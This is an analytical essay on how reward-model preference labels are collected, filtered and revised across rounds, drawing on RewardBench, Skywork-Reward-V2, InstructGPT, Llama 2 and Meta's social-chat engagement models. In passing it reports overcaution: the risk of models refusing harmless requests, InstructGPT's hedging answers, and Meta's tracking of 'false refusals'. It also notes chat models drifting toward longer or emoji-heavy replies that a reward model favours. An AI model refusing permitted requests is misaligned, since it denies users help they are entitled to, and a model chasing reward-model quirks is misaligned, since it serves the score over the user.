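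Filtering improved the reward model, at least on RewardBench. With both filters, the 2024 model scored 93.7. Putting back the pairs with widely spread labels lowered this to 92.7, and then using all the labels instead of the closest three lowered it to 92.3. On the benchmark's hardest chat questions, the corresponding scores were 85.7, 84.2 and 82.2. The second overall drop is small, since removing the few prompts that resembled RewardBench's own also lowered the score by 0.4 points. But both the overall and hard-chat scores fell each time a filter was removed.

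This is good evidence for filtering when one reply is better than the other. RewardBench consists mostly of such cases, for example a correct solution against an incorrect one, and an annotator who dissents there has probably missed something. With engagingness, the dissenter may have different taste. NVIDIA said it removed wide disagreements in 2025 because annotators had overlooked something or the task was "overly subjective". A dataset about engagingness would consist largely of such subjective tasks, and the filter would leave the pairs on which annotators' tastes happen to agree.

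### Skywork-Reward-V2 and contested pairs

NVIDIA learned which pairs were contested by paying several people to label each one. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had language models estimate this before human annotation began. The models tagged each pair with how objective and how controversial the preference was, and wrote a guideline for that pair alone. Human annotators corrected the tags on the pairs they labelled and followed a protocol with different instructions for each level of objectivity and controversy. They had to check facts with a search engine and could consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves.

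These human labels served as a test set. Language models labelled the training pairs, guided by similar human-labelled examples. After each round of training, the researchers identified the human labels that the reward model had failed to predict and collected more pairs like those. For each human-labelled pair, they retrieved eight similar pairs if the reward model gave the human's choice a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, and otherwise $8(1-p)$, rounded up.

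This concentrates effort where the reward model is weak on factual questions, but on matters of taste it can also concentrate effort on disagreement that no reward model could resolve. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 on one type of pair, and the reward model correctly predicts a probability of 0.6. The rule retrieves four pairs when the annotator sides with the majority and eight when she doesn't, or 5.6 on average. If annotators split 95 to 5 on another type, and the model predicts that split correctly too, the average is 1.35. The contested type gets about four times as many new pairs, even though the reward model already predicts both splits correctly.

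In the second stage, Liu and colleagues applied their reward models to tens of millions of public pairs, with no further human labelling. When the best model was confident about a pair, they kept it without a new label, which favoured pairs that matched what the model had already learned. They trained the final models on 26 million of their 40 million pairs.

One of their models with 8 billion parameters scored 93.7% on RewardBench, level with NVIDIA's filtered 2024 model, which is nearly nine times larger. The same model scored 70.6% on PPE Preference, which tests agreement with real human preferences. Noisy test labels may explain part of the gap between the two scores.

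Annotators would lose this protocol's main advantage when judging engagingness, because they can't use a search engine to check whether a question about a free Monday is inviting. They would have to rely on the guideline that a language model wrote for each pair. That could make the labels more consistent, but the standard would vary between conversations, and much of it would come from the language model's criteria for engagingness.

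### Checking and paying annotators

A company can also try to catch careless work before it becomes a label. *How Humans Help LLMs* models an annotator who judges some pairs attentively and chooses at random on the rest, and the company can't tell which pairs got attention. The paper proposes checking annotators against their own earlier answers instead of an expert's.

A simple calculation shows why this could work better for matters of taste. Suppose that annotators choose at random when inattentive, and that when attentive they always repeat their own choice but agree with the expert only 70% of the time, because tastes differ. An annotator who is attentive on 90% of pairs will match the expert on 68% and their own earlier labels on 90.5%. One who is attentive on 60% will match the expert on 62% and their own earlier labels on 68%. At conventional error rates (5% false alarms, 80% detection),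 telling the two apart takes about 380 comparisons with the expert but only about 20 repeated pairs. Real annotators sometimes change their minds even when attentive, so the actual advantage would be smaller.

The same paper analyses how to base annotators' pay on these checks. It compares a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the score, and measures how far each falls short of what the company could achieve if it saw every annotator's effort directly. With steadily rising pay, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of checks. With the threshold bonus, it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the first shortfall to a quarter of its size and the second to about 44%.

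When the quality is subjective, paying annotators for consistency can reward careless work. An annotator who always picks the reply that ends on a question will match her earlier answers perfectly without reading either reply in full. Paying for agreement with colleagues is no better, since it rewards people for guessing the popular choice and hiding their own taste. Repeated pairs are therefore safer as a way to find careless annotators than as the only basis for their pay.

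The size of the workforce also limits what a company can check. The 2023 project averaged about 186 finished replies per annotator, so having each person repeat 20 would have been affordable. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on the 2025 release. With three to five labels per pair, they averaged between 19 and 32 labels each in the finished dataset, so repeating 20 pairs per person would have added well over half to the labelling cost.

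## Collecting labels in rounds: InstructGPT and Llama 2

NVIDIA revised its guidelines between releases but published each release as a separate dataset. A company that pools its batches, as Anthropic did, trains one reward model on two standards if it revises its guidelines between rounds. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) and Meta's Llama 2 (2023) show how much the instructions and the replies can change between rounds. Much stronger models have replaced them, but the two papers describe the annotation in some detail.

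### InstructGPT's changing instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork. It screened candidates by how often they agreed with its researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking replies, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

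Annotators who passed the screening agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, and didn't use their labels for training. Annotators in this group agreed with each other on 77.3% of comparisons. They may have judged easier comparisons, but there is no evidence here that screening made annotators' rankings more alike.

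OpenAI also divided its training annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's preferences, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the training groups. Most of what a reward model learned from one set of annotators therefore carried over to the others.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports in an appendix that OpenAI's instructions to annotators changed during the project. The researchers gave annotators feedback, changed the extra questions about each reply, and came to understand better what they wanted to measure. They also rewrote confusing or inconsistent passages in the instructions. Annotators could ask about hard cases in a shared chat room, where a researcher's answer could change the standard without changing the written instructions.

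OpenAI at first also asked annotators whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it made them speculate too much about how customers would use the text. It then asked narrower questions, such as whether a reply contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Changes like this leave gaps in the data. For example, annotators marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous, but the test set has no figure for that question. It does have one for "intent unclear", also 7.9%. The two questions may measure the same thing, but the matching figures don't prove it.

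The largest documented difference was between training and evaluation. Annotators labelling training data had to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, OpenAI put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. Evaluators could still favour a reply that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical advice.

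Suppose a user asks for an advertisement claiming that a herbal tea cures insomnia. One reply supplies it, and the other points out that the claim is false and offers an honest version. Labelers should probably prefer the first reply under the training priorities and the second under the evaluation priorities. OpenAI said the evaluation priorities reflected what it really cared about. Training for those priorities would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, and risked making it refuse harmless ones too.

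The two standards seem to have favored the same response in most pairs. Under the evaluation instructions, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. InstructGPT models also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks that called for using only the supplied text. The standards conflicted on requests for harmful text. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic output, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, as one would expect when annotators put helpfulness first.

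Instructions can also have side effects. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. OpenAI's researchers suspected this was partly because they had told annotators to reward epistemic humility (admitting uncertainty). They did not test this and wrote that the effect of different instructions on labels and model behaviour needed more study.

### Llama 2's weekly batches

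Most of the replies that OpenAI's annotators compared came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Meta instead kept updating the chat model that wrote the replies. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, because Meta brought in more annotators and they worked faster with practice. The first seven batches make up about a fifth of the data.

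Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two versions of the model, and said how much better their choice was. Meta used separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model for each. It held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing. On comparisons of its own kind, each reward model chose the same reply as the annotator this often:

| Annotator's preference | Helpfulness | Safety |
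|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The reward models did little better than guessing when two replies were nearly tied. Annotators also agreed with each other less on similar replies, so noisy labels probably explain part of the models' low accuracy. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different replies matters most for improving the chat model.

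Over the 14 batches, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to better chat models, since two good replies are hard to choose between. Meta also had annotators start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones.

A growing share of near-ties lowers measured accuracy even if the reward model gets no worse at any kind of comparison. Using the helpfulness figures from the table, overall accuracy would be 66.0% if each of the four preference strengths made up a quarter of a batch. It would be 61.7% if a later batch had 10% significant preferences, 20% ordinary ones, 30% slight ones and 40% near-ties. A company that looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that its reward model had deteriorated.

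Reward models can also actually get worse. Touvron and colleagues warn that accuracy can drop quickly when an updated chat model writes replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. Suppose an early chat model often answers the woman who quit her job with irrelevant advice about her CV. The reward model learns to score relevant replies higher, which is enough to identify the better reply in most early comparisons. After a few rounds, every reply is relevant, and the choice depends on warmth or timing, which the old labels contain little information about.

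Meta therefore collected labels on replies from its latest chat models before each new round of tuning. It also included replies from the previous version, which let it compare the two versions on new prompts without extra labeling.

### New replies or a new standard

Meta's problem arose because annotators were judging new kinds of reply. Similar symptoms can appear when annotators judge the same kinds of reply by a new standard. In both cases, the old reward model predicts the newest labels less accurately, and the share of annotators who prefer, for example, replies that end on a question may change.

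The two shifts affect old labels differently. If only the replies have changed, a label that favours a congratulation over irrelevant CV advice is still correct, though it no longer helps much. The company should keep it and collect labels on newer replies. If the guidelines now discourage closing questions, an old label that favours the question about the free Monday is wrong by the new standard, and collecting more labels doesn't correct it.

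To distinguish the two shifts, the company can mix old pairs into new batches without telling annotators which they are, as it would to detect annotation drift. Because the replies in those pairs are fixed, the standard has changed if annotators now choose differently more often than their ordinary inconsistency would explain. About 360 old pairs are enough to detect a fall from 70% to 60% in how often annotators choose the longer reply (5% significance, 80% power), and fewer are needed if annotators are fairly self-consistent. The company can also have some annotators judge new pairs under the old guidelines. The edit doesn't affect those judgments, so any change in them comes from the replies or from annotation drift.

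### What happens when the labels mix

Pooling equal batches from before and after a guideline change can cancel out a preference, as with the rule about closing questions. Unequal batches can leave the reward model with the wrong preference. Suppose that annotators following the old guidelines choose the longer reply in 70% of pairs. The company then asks for concise replies, and annotators choose the longer one in 30%. If $w$ is the share of training pairs with old labels, the share of all labels that favour the longer reply is

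$$0.7w + 0.3(1-w) = 0.3 + 0.4w$$

With equal amounts of old and new data, the longer reply wins 50% of comparisons, which again cancels the preference. With three parts old data to one part new, it wins 60%. The reward model then scores longer replies about 0.41 higher on average, so the company will get longer replies even though it asked for shorter ones. A reward model trained on the new labels alone would have scored longer replies 0.85 lower.

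The timing of a change like this matters a good deal when batches grow. With Meta's batch sizes, if the change came after the seventh week, 20% of the final labels would predate it and 38% of all labels would favour the longer reply. If it came after the twelfth week, those shares would be 68% and 57%.

Collecting more labels in the same proportions doesn't correct the estimate. With 1,000 labels in a three-to-one mixture, the share favouring the longer reply will usually fall within three points of 60%, and with 100,000 it will usually fall within 0.3 points. The larger dataset reduces random error, but the estimate still settles on 60% instead of the 30% expected under the new guidelines.

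Adding only new labels helps, but slowly. A company with 75,000 old labels and 25,000 new ones would need 50,000 more new ones to reach 50%, or 500,000 more to reach 35%.

This calculation assumes that the reward model can't distinguish old pairs from new ones. If later replies also differ in topic or tone, the model may learn that length is good in one kind of reply and bad in another. Llama 2 gives some evidence that this happens. Meta trained its reward models partly on public preference datasets, labelled by other people to other standards, and saw no harm from it. But some of those datasets contain summaries or forum answers, which are easy to distinguish from chat. Two batches of ordinary chat labelled a month apart would be much harder to distinguish from each other.

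The cleanest way for a company to avoid the mixture is to relabel all the old pairs under the new guidelines, so that every label follows one standard. In the example, at least 40 of every 100 old labels would have to change. However, the company would be paying for judgements on replies that the current chat model may no longer write. Relabelling only the pairs whose replies differ a lot in length would be cheaper, since the edit should hardly affect the others.

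Dropping the old batches brings the share down to 30% at once, but it also discards their information about qualities the edit didn't change, such as accuracy. Meta had a similar problem when it fine-tuned each version of its chat model only on replies from the version before, and the third version became worse at writing rhymes. Touvron and colleagues report that including the best replies from all earlier versions solved the problem.

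Tagging keeps all the data. The company records which guidelines each label follows and gives the reward model that information as part of its input. In a simplified form, the score is

$$r = q + b_{\text{version}} \times \text{length}$$

Here $q$ covers everything that both versions of the guidelines reward. Old and new labels both help to estimate $q$, but only new labels determine $b_{\text{new}}$, the effect of length under the new guidelines. When training the chat model, the company uses scores computed with the new tag. Tagging works only if there are enough new labels to learn from and the vendor has recorded the version correctly, so it can't account for a change that someone made in a chat room and didn't record.

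Meta applied the same idea more strictly by training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. On helpfulness comparisons, the safety model was right 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%, so labels collected under one set of guidelines were a poor substitute for labels collected under the other.

### Criteria discovered while grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that a company can write its final guidelines before the first batch, which would eliminate these problems. The researchers observed nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks of language-model output. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad and wrote or edited criteria for the checks.

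Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading led them to revise those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Even those who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria kept refining them afterwards, and participants went back to change earlier grades. Some criteria also seemed to depend on the outputs people saw. For engagingness, for instance, few people would think to write a rule against ending every reply with "Isn't that exciting?" until a chat model started doing it.

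Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. That is a strong claim to base on nine people using one tool, but it fits OpenAI's account of learning what it wanted to measure as the project went on. It is also a good argument for changing guidelines, because if a company keeps a bad rule for consistency, its annotators will apply the rule reliably and its reward model will learn it well.

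The practitioners were setting their own standard, however, while paid annotators usually apply someone else's. The study therefore applies most directly to the people who write the guidelines. They should grade a good number of pairs themselves before the first batch, and again whenever the chat model's replies change noticeably. They would then make many of their discoveries while the guidelines are still easy to change. Annotators should not each revise the criteria privately, because that would only produce annotation drift. Meta's later engagement models provide some evidence of how much a company gains by then leaving the guidelines alone.

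### Whose judgement the labels express

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators and uses these roles to work out how developers should select, instruct and check them and combine their labels. Whether a company is entitled to change its guidelines between rounds, after seeing the labels, also depends on which role it wants annotators to play.

In Coyne's first role, extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. He counts InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When annotators have this role, designers can edit the guidelines whenever they change their minds, and old labels that conflict with the new view become errors. Fixed instructions save money and prevent confusion, but designers don't owe them to the annotators.

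Annotators can also supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. In that case, designers should edit the question only to make it clearer or more relevant. If they reword it because they dislike the answers, they are tampering with the evidence. Fixed wording is particularly valuable when measuring preferences, because a pollster who changes a question between surveys can't easily tell whether opinion has changed. Labels collected under the old wording are still evidence about the old question.

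The third role is authority. Annotators chosen to represent the population have some right to decide how the model should behave, whether or not the designers agree. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. The designers still choose the question, but they should not interfere once the process is set up. If they rewrite the guidelines to get different labels, they take the decision away from the annotators. To change the question properly, they would have to ask a representative group the new one. Screening annotators for agreement with the company's researchers, as OpenAI did, is incompatible with this role.

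Vague instructions can mix these roles within a single batch of labels. OpenAI told evaluators to make sure replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne objects that annotators couldn't know whether to apply company policy, their own views or those of the community. If annotators choose differently, their labels follow different standards even though they have all read the same instructions.

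For matters of style, such as whether a chat model should sound excited or neutral, Coyne favours extension, possibly combined with evidence about what customers like, because he thinks style has no objectively correct answer and companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk. Engagingness fits this only in part. Annotators who choose the reply that best suits the personality a company wants are applying a standard that the company can redefine. But choosing the reply that most users would answer is a prediction, which users' behaviour can prove wrong. A company that switches from the first criterion to the second between rounds has changed its standard, even if its guidelines still use the word "engaging".

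## Stable guidelines over four batches: Meta's engagement reward models

Meta says it mostly kept its guidelines the same. Between January 2024 and April 2025, it built 15 generations of a social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where users create AI characters and talk to them. In their March 2026 report, Nie and colleagues argue that labels from different months worked well together because the guidelines were consistent. They also tested four reward models on four batches of labels, so readers can check this argument in some detail.

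### How Meta collected its labels

The conversations came from two sources. Meta put each finished version in an internal interface, where vendor staff, user-experience researchers and content specialists chatted with it and gave feedback. After the public launch in July 2024, users supplied millions more conversations. Meta filtered these for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and sampled from the rest. At least 10% of the sample had to be opening exchanges, and no character could account for more than 3%.

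Annotators saw the character's description, the conversation so far and the latest reply or replies. In static annotation, they judged the end of an existing conversation. In interactive annotation, they chatted with the character themselves and judged its replies after every turn. If the woman who quit her job tells a character who is a retired sea captain about it, a static annotator reads her message and compares two of the captain's answers. An interactive annotator has to come up with his own message to the captain first, so all his labels are about conversations he helped write.

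The annotators' main task for training the reward models was to rank two replies by how engaging they were. They also answered questions about quality and rewrote poor replies according to set guidelines. The questions changed over time, but Meta always kept two. One was whether the reply was a false refusal, meaning the character turned down a harmless request. The other was whether it was templated, meaning it repeated a phrase or pattern found in other replies.

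In a separate workflow, annotators mildly provoked the character to see whether it kept to its description. They tagged replies that contradicted the description and wrote a new reply if both candidates did. For pictures that the chat model sent without being asked, Meta had several people review each case and kept only the cases with high agreement.

To get a second reply for a pair, Meta either sampled one from a pool of models or had a model rewrite a reply using prompts designed by experts. It then filtered the pairs using criteria that included differences in length and emoji count. Nie and colleagues wanted to keep the reward model from learning to favor replies for being longer. They also compared chosen and rejected replies to find other cues it might rely on, such as the phrase "I feel like".

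These filters partly serve the purpose of a guideline, without relying on annotators to follow it. For example, removing pairs with very different emoji counts limits the influence of emojis even if annotators don't ignore them. The filters also make the remaining pairs harder for a reward model to predict.

Nie and colleagues do not print the guidelines or the exact question about engagingness. The dialogue studies found that different wordings can produce very different labels, so it's hard to say which sense of "engaging" Meta's models learned.

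### Four reward models on four batches

Meta trained a new reward model after each batch, using all the data collected by then. The batches are dated September 23, October 18, November 18 and December 29, 2024. Meta released its next chat model exactly one week after each date, from version 10 to version 13.

The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each reward model chose the same reply as the annotator. Italics mark batches that the reward model had not yet trained on.

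| Format | Latest batch in training | Sept. batch | Oct. batch | Nov. batch | Dec. batch | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | September | 72.5 | *57.2* | *55.8* | *57.5* | 65.2 |
| Static | October | 71.5 | 72.1 | *55.7* | *55.5* | 67.2 |
| Static | November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | *61.9* | 72.0 |
| Static | December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 74.6 |
| Interactive | September | 60.8 | *50.3* | *50.0* | *51.3* | 57.3 |
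| Interactive | October | 63.4 | 64.4 | *51.0* | *52.1* | 62.7 |
| Interactive | November | 64.5 | 62.4 | 62.8 | *54.6* | 63.2 |
| Interactive | December | 64.4 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 66.9 | 65.0 |

On static batches they had not seen, the reward models were right on about 55 to 62% of pairs. After a batch was added to the training data, accuracy on it rose to 72–74%. On interactive batches, accuracy rose from 50–55% before they were added to 61–67% after. Accuracy on earlier batches fell by at most two points from one reward model to the next.

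Nie and colleagues infer from this that the labels did not contradict one another. They credit a decision to keep the guidelines consistent and make only minimal adjustments when product changes required them.

### Looking for a conflict

By December, the reward model had become slightly better at predicting September's labels. Earlier batches allow six comparisons, three in each format, and in five of them the final model scored higher than the first model trained on that batch. The average gain across all six was 1.7 points. If the December guidelines had contradicted the September ones, the model would have had to fit both and would probably have got worse at predicting September's labels. At least some of what annotators rewarded later must therefore have matched what they rewarded before.

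This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every reward model after the first still trained on the September labels and should be able to keep predicting them.

A conflict between the old and new standards might also lower accuracy on the new batch. As in the earlier example of longer and shorter replies, a reward model trained mostly on old labels should follow the old standard. Meta doesn't give the batch sizes, but the all-data score is an average over the batches, so one can roughly estimate each batch's weight. For static data, the best fit is about 54% for September (possibly including earlier data), 18% for October, 17% for November and 11% for December. If the training data had similar proportions, older labels outnumbered December's by about eight to one.

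Suppose an edit in December reversed the right answer on one pair in ten. A reward model that followed the old standard would be right on 74.2% of ordinary pairs but only 25.8% of the reversed ones. Its accuracy on the December batch would be

$$0.9 \times 74.2\% + 0.1 \times 25.8\% = 69.4\%$$

or almost five points lower than without the edit. The actual figure was 74.2%, the highest that any reward model reached on its newest static batch. The newest interactive batch also had the highest score of its kind. I.e. this check finds no sign of a large conflict either, and it is arguably better support for Meta's claim than the scores on old batches. It could still miss a conflict if the December pairs happened to be easier to judge.

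The table could also miss a change in standard because a large reward model can learn two standards at once if the old and new pairs look different. Meta's pairs probably did, since the chat model kept changing. The reward model might learn to favour a joke in replies that resemble version 9's and penalise it in replies that resemble version 12's. Both batches would then score well in the table, but the reward model's standard would depend on the style of the reply, which is a serious problem when the next chat model has a new style.

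The low scores on unseen batches fit this explanation well. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captures "relatively distinct preference patterns". If so, the batches had little chance to conflict, because labels about unrelated choices can coexist without contradicting one another, whether or not the guidelines changed.

### How much of the gain is accumulation

The all-data score rose by 9.4 points on static pairs and 7.7 on interactive ones. Nie and colleagues take this steady rise as evidence that preference quality accumulated, but the test set stayed the same while the training data expanded to cover more of it. The first reward model had trained on only one of the four batches and was close to guessing on the other three, while the last had trained on all four.

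With the estimated weights, about nine-tenths of the gain on static data comes from batches that the last reward model was trained on but the first was not. On interactive data the share is about two-thirds, although the weights fit less well there. A reward model that learned each month's labels separately would show much the same gain.

The score on a single batch that was in the training data throughout is a better measure of accumulation. On the September batch, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.2% for static pairs and from 60.8% to 64.4% for interactive ones. It is hard to tell whether these gains are real without knowing the sizes of the test sets. If each set had 1,000 pairs and the two reward models ranked a fifth of them differently, the difference in accuracy would be uncertain by about 2.8 points either way. The static gain of 1.7 points could then easily be chance, while the interactive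 gain of 3.6 points probably wouldn't be.

How well the reward model predicts the next batch matters more to a company about to train a new chat model, and those results are mixed. Adding October's labels did not improve accuracy on November's static pairs (55.8% without them, 55.7% with them), but adding November's labels raised accuracy on December's static pairs from 55.5% to 61.9%. The replies may have changed less between November and December, or there may finally have been enough labels for the reward model to learn something general, but three transitions are too few to tell.

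### The changes Meta made along the way

The claim of stable guidelines also needs qualifying, because Meta changed several things that affect labels. It revised the questions about quality in response to user feedback, new abilities such as image generation, and failures it needed to fix. Version 9 added image generation on request, and version 10, released on September 30 between the first two batches, began sending images unprompted. Meta also collected extra preference pairs to correct its reward model's bias towards English replies in Hindi conversations.

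Even if the engagingness question stayed exactly the same throughout, new questions can change how annotators answer it. An annotator who has just judged a reply to be templated will probably rank it lower.

The clearest exception to the policy concerns emojis. According to Nie and colleagues, emoji use rose sharply around versions 11 and 12 and made replies seem templated and inauthentic. Version 12 also did worse with users. In response, Meta adjusted the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data for versions 13 to 15, and emoji use fell.

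The size of the rise is unclear. The text gives the relative change in emoji use as 238.5%. But the table of results by version lists emojis in 15.9% of version 11's replies and 16.7% of version 12's, well below the 27.8% for version 1, and it has no emoji figures after version 12. The two sets of numbers can't both describe the same replies, so perhaps they come from different prompts.

It is also unclear whether annotators' preferences caused the problem. In a separate experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning because the chat model imitated earlier turns of the conversation, which a stricter guideline would do little to prevent. And since Meta changed the guidelines and the data together, it is impossible to tell how much the new guideline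 contributed.

Version 12 came out on November 25, a week after the third batch, and version 13 on January 5, a week after the fourth. If Meta edited its guidelines in time for version 13's training data, the December batch contains some labels collected under the new rule. In that case, the table includes a guideline change that did no visible harm, since the November reward model predicted December's labels better than any earlier reward model had predicted the batch after its own.

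That would mean a company can make a small correction without spoiling its old data. But Meta may have made the edit later, for version 14 or 15, after the last batch in the table. The emoji filter would also have hidden most of the effect, because the new rule matters for pairs with very different emoji counts, and Meta had already been filtering pairs by that difference.

Companies commonly change several parts of the process at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as a process in which developers keep updating preference data, evaluation prompts and safety policies. Because of these other changes, a company that never edits its guidelines will find it hard to show the effect of keeping them fixed.

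Instructions can also change without anyone editing the document, as they could in OpenAI's chat room. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an interview study, found that customers sometimes explained details in meetings, where they were easily forgotten, and that vendors interpreted the same rules differently. The interviewees worked on perception systems, where annotators' questions mostly had right answers. With engagingness, a remark in a meeting such as "we want it a bit more playful" could change the labels more.

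### Why new batches were so hard to predict

The September reward model ranked 50.0% of November's interactive pairs correctly, no better than chance. Even Llama 2's safety reward model did better on helpfulness comparisons.

Most of the new choices probably depended on something the old labels didn't cover. A reversed standard can't be the main explanation, because a reward model that is right on 63% of pairs under the old standard would drop to 50% only if half of all the answers flipped, which is too large a change to call a minimal adjustment.

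The most obvious reason is new replies, since models differ in their writing patterns, as Lambert notes. Meta's chat models changed between batches, with replies averaging 55.2 tokens (words or pieces of words) in version 9 and 45.2 in version 10. The two batches collected after those releases probably contained noticeably different replies, although the pool of models that supplied alternatives may have reduced the difference.

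The way Meta made its pairs could also have contributed. Suppose that in September, replies rewritten with one expert prompt usually beat the originals. The reward model could then score well on that batch by recognising the rewrites. If the experts used another prompt in October, recognising the September rewrites would no longer help. Accuracy on a batch would then jump sharply once it joined the training data, but be poor on the next batch, as in the table, even if annotators' idea of engagingness never changed. This is a guess, but Meta could easily check it by comparing accuracy on pairs with and without a rewritten reply.

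New annotators could have a similar effect, particularly on interactive data, where the annotator supplies half the conversation. A team that tests characters with riddles produces different pairs from one that flirts with them, and may well have different tastes too. Nie and colleagues attribute the low interactive scores to the dynamic nature of such conversations, which is plausible but doesn't separate the effect of the conversations from that of the annotators. If Meta kept track of who labelled what, it could test the September reward model separately on December labels from people who had worked on both batches and from newcomers. A clearly higher score on the returning annotators' labels would suggest that personal taste or habit plays a part.

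Annotation can drift even if the same people stay. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) measured this in a small study of a phrasing habit in research papers. Two annotators marked, among other things, whether an example was annoying, which is about as subjective as engagingness. The study repeated 80 items without telling them. One gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The few changes in each direction on the "annoying" label did not amount to a significant shift.

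But one annotator marked 5.6% of recent papers' items as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. Her rate was flat within each batch, so a company that watched only for gradual change during a batch would have missed the jump. The researchers had analysed the first batch before the second began, and knowing the results may have influenced her. Such jumps do happen, but two annotators are too few to estimate how common they are.

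The usual defence is to average over many people, on the assumption that one annotator's bad week cancels out another's good one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain when that would fail. They suggest that stressful working conditions may change what annotators reward, and that people under the same conditions may change in the same direction. In their notation, the reward model learns an average over the states $s$ that annotators were in:

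$$\bar{p}(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[p_s(y \succ y')\right]$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability that an annotator in state $s$ prefers reply $y$. Suppose rested annotators choose the question about the free Monday 60% of the time and exhausted ones 40%. If exhausted people produce three-quarters of December's labels because of a deadline, the share of labels favoring the question falls to 45%. Adding annotators under the same deadline wouldn't correct this, and measuring agreement within the batch wouldn't reveal it.

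Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis. They note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from safety labelling and content moderation, with much less about preference ranking. But the same vendor may move people between moderation or safety work and preference ranking. Unchanged guidelines would not protect against this drift.

### Relabelling an old batch

The table can't separate these explanations because everything in it changed at the same time. It lacks the test with hidden old pairs, in which annotators would have relabelled some of September's pairs mixed into the December batch.

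To separate the effect of the guidelines from the effect of the annotators, Meta would give the old pairs to two randomly chosen groups of December annotators, one using the current guidelines and the other using September's. A difference between the groups would come from the edit to the guidelines, while a difference between the September-guidelines group and the original labels would come from drift or changes in the workforce. The September-guidelines group should be people who have never used the new guidelines, because annotators who have would find it hard to set them aside.

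The comparison should look for a change in a particular direction, because overall agreement is a less sensitive measure. If September's annotators agreed with one another on 65% of pairs, an edit that reversed one answer in ten would lower agreement between old and new labels only to 62%. Detecting that drop would take about 4,000 pairs in each group (at 5% significance and 80% power). But suppose the edit discourages emojis, and the share of annotators who choose the reply with more of them drops from 60% to 40%. Detecting that change would take about 95 pairs per group, provided that Meta picks pairs whose replies differ in their number of emojis. Some of those pairs would have to come from before Meta's emoji filter.

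*WhoSaidIt* (2026) comes fairly close to this experiment. The task is to guess a speaker's attributes from text in several languages. After refining the guidelines, the researchers relabelled existing items and calculated kappa between the original and new labels. The labels for "elderly" and "meat-eater" largely stayed the same, while those for "child" and "serious" changed substantially. One revision can therefore affect some labels much more than others, which is a good reason to check each quality separately before deciding whether to keep old data.

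Those items came from a subset chosen because of disagreement, so their labels probably changed more than those of ordinary items would have. No comparison group relabelled the items under the old guidelines, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency, which would be worse for a vague attribute like "serious" whatever the guidelines said.

Relabelling would show whether Meta's standard was stable, but not whether that stability allowed the labels to accumulate. To test that, Meta needs a comparison with changed guidelines. It could have the December pairs labelled twice, once under the original guidelines and once under a changed version, and measure how much the earlier batches help a reward model predict each set of labels. If the earlier batches add four points under the original guidelines and one under the changed version, the gain from keeping the guidelines stable is three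 points.

A simulation could provide an inexpensive first answer. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training with a large reward model in place of the annotators, so the labelling standard never changed. The model labelled replies to 1,000 instructions in each round. Training on all rounds together gave better results than training on the latest round alone, although most methods improved little after the third round.

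That result shows the effect of accumulating labels under a perfectly stable standard, at least for very small models (the chat model had 410 million parameters, against 70 billion for Meta's). Wolf and colleagues also tried a sample from all rounds that was no bigger than one round's data, and it did only slightly better than the latest round. Most of the benefit of keeping old labels therefore seems to come from having more labels. To test an unstable standard, one could change the simulated annotator's preferences after the second round and see whether the old labels start to hurt. If they still help after a modest change, stable guidelines matter less than Meta thinks.

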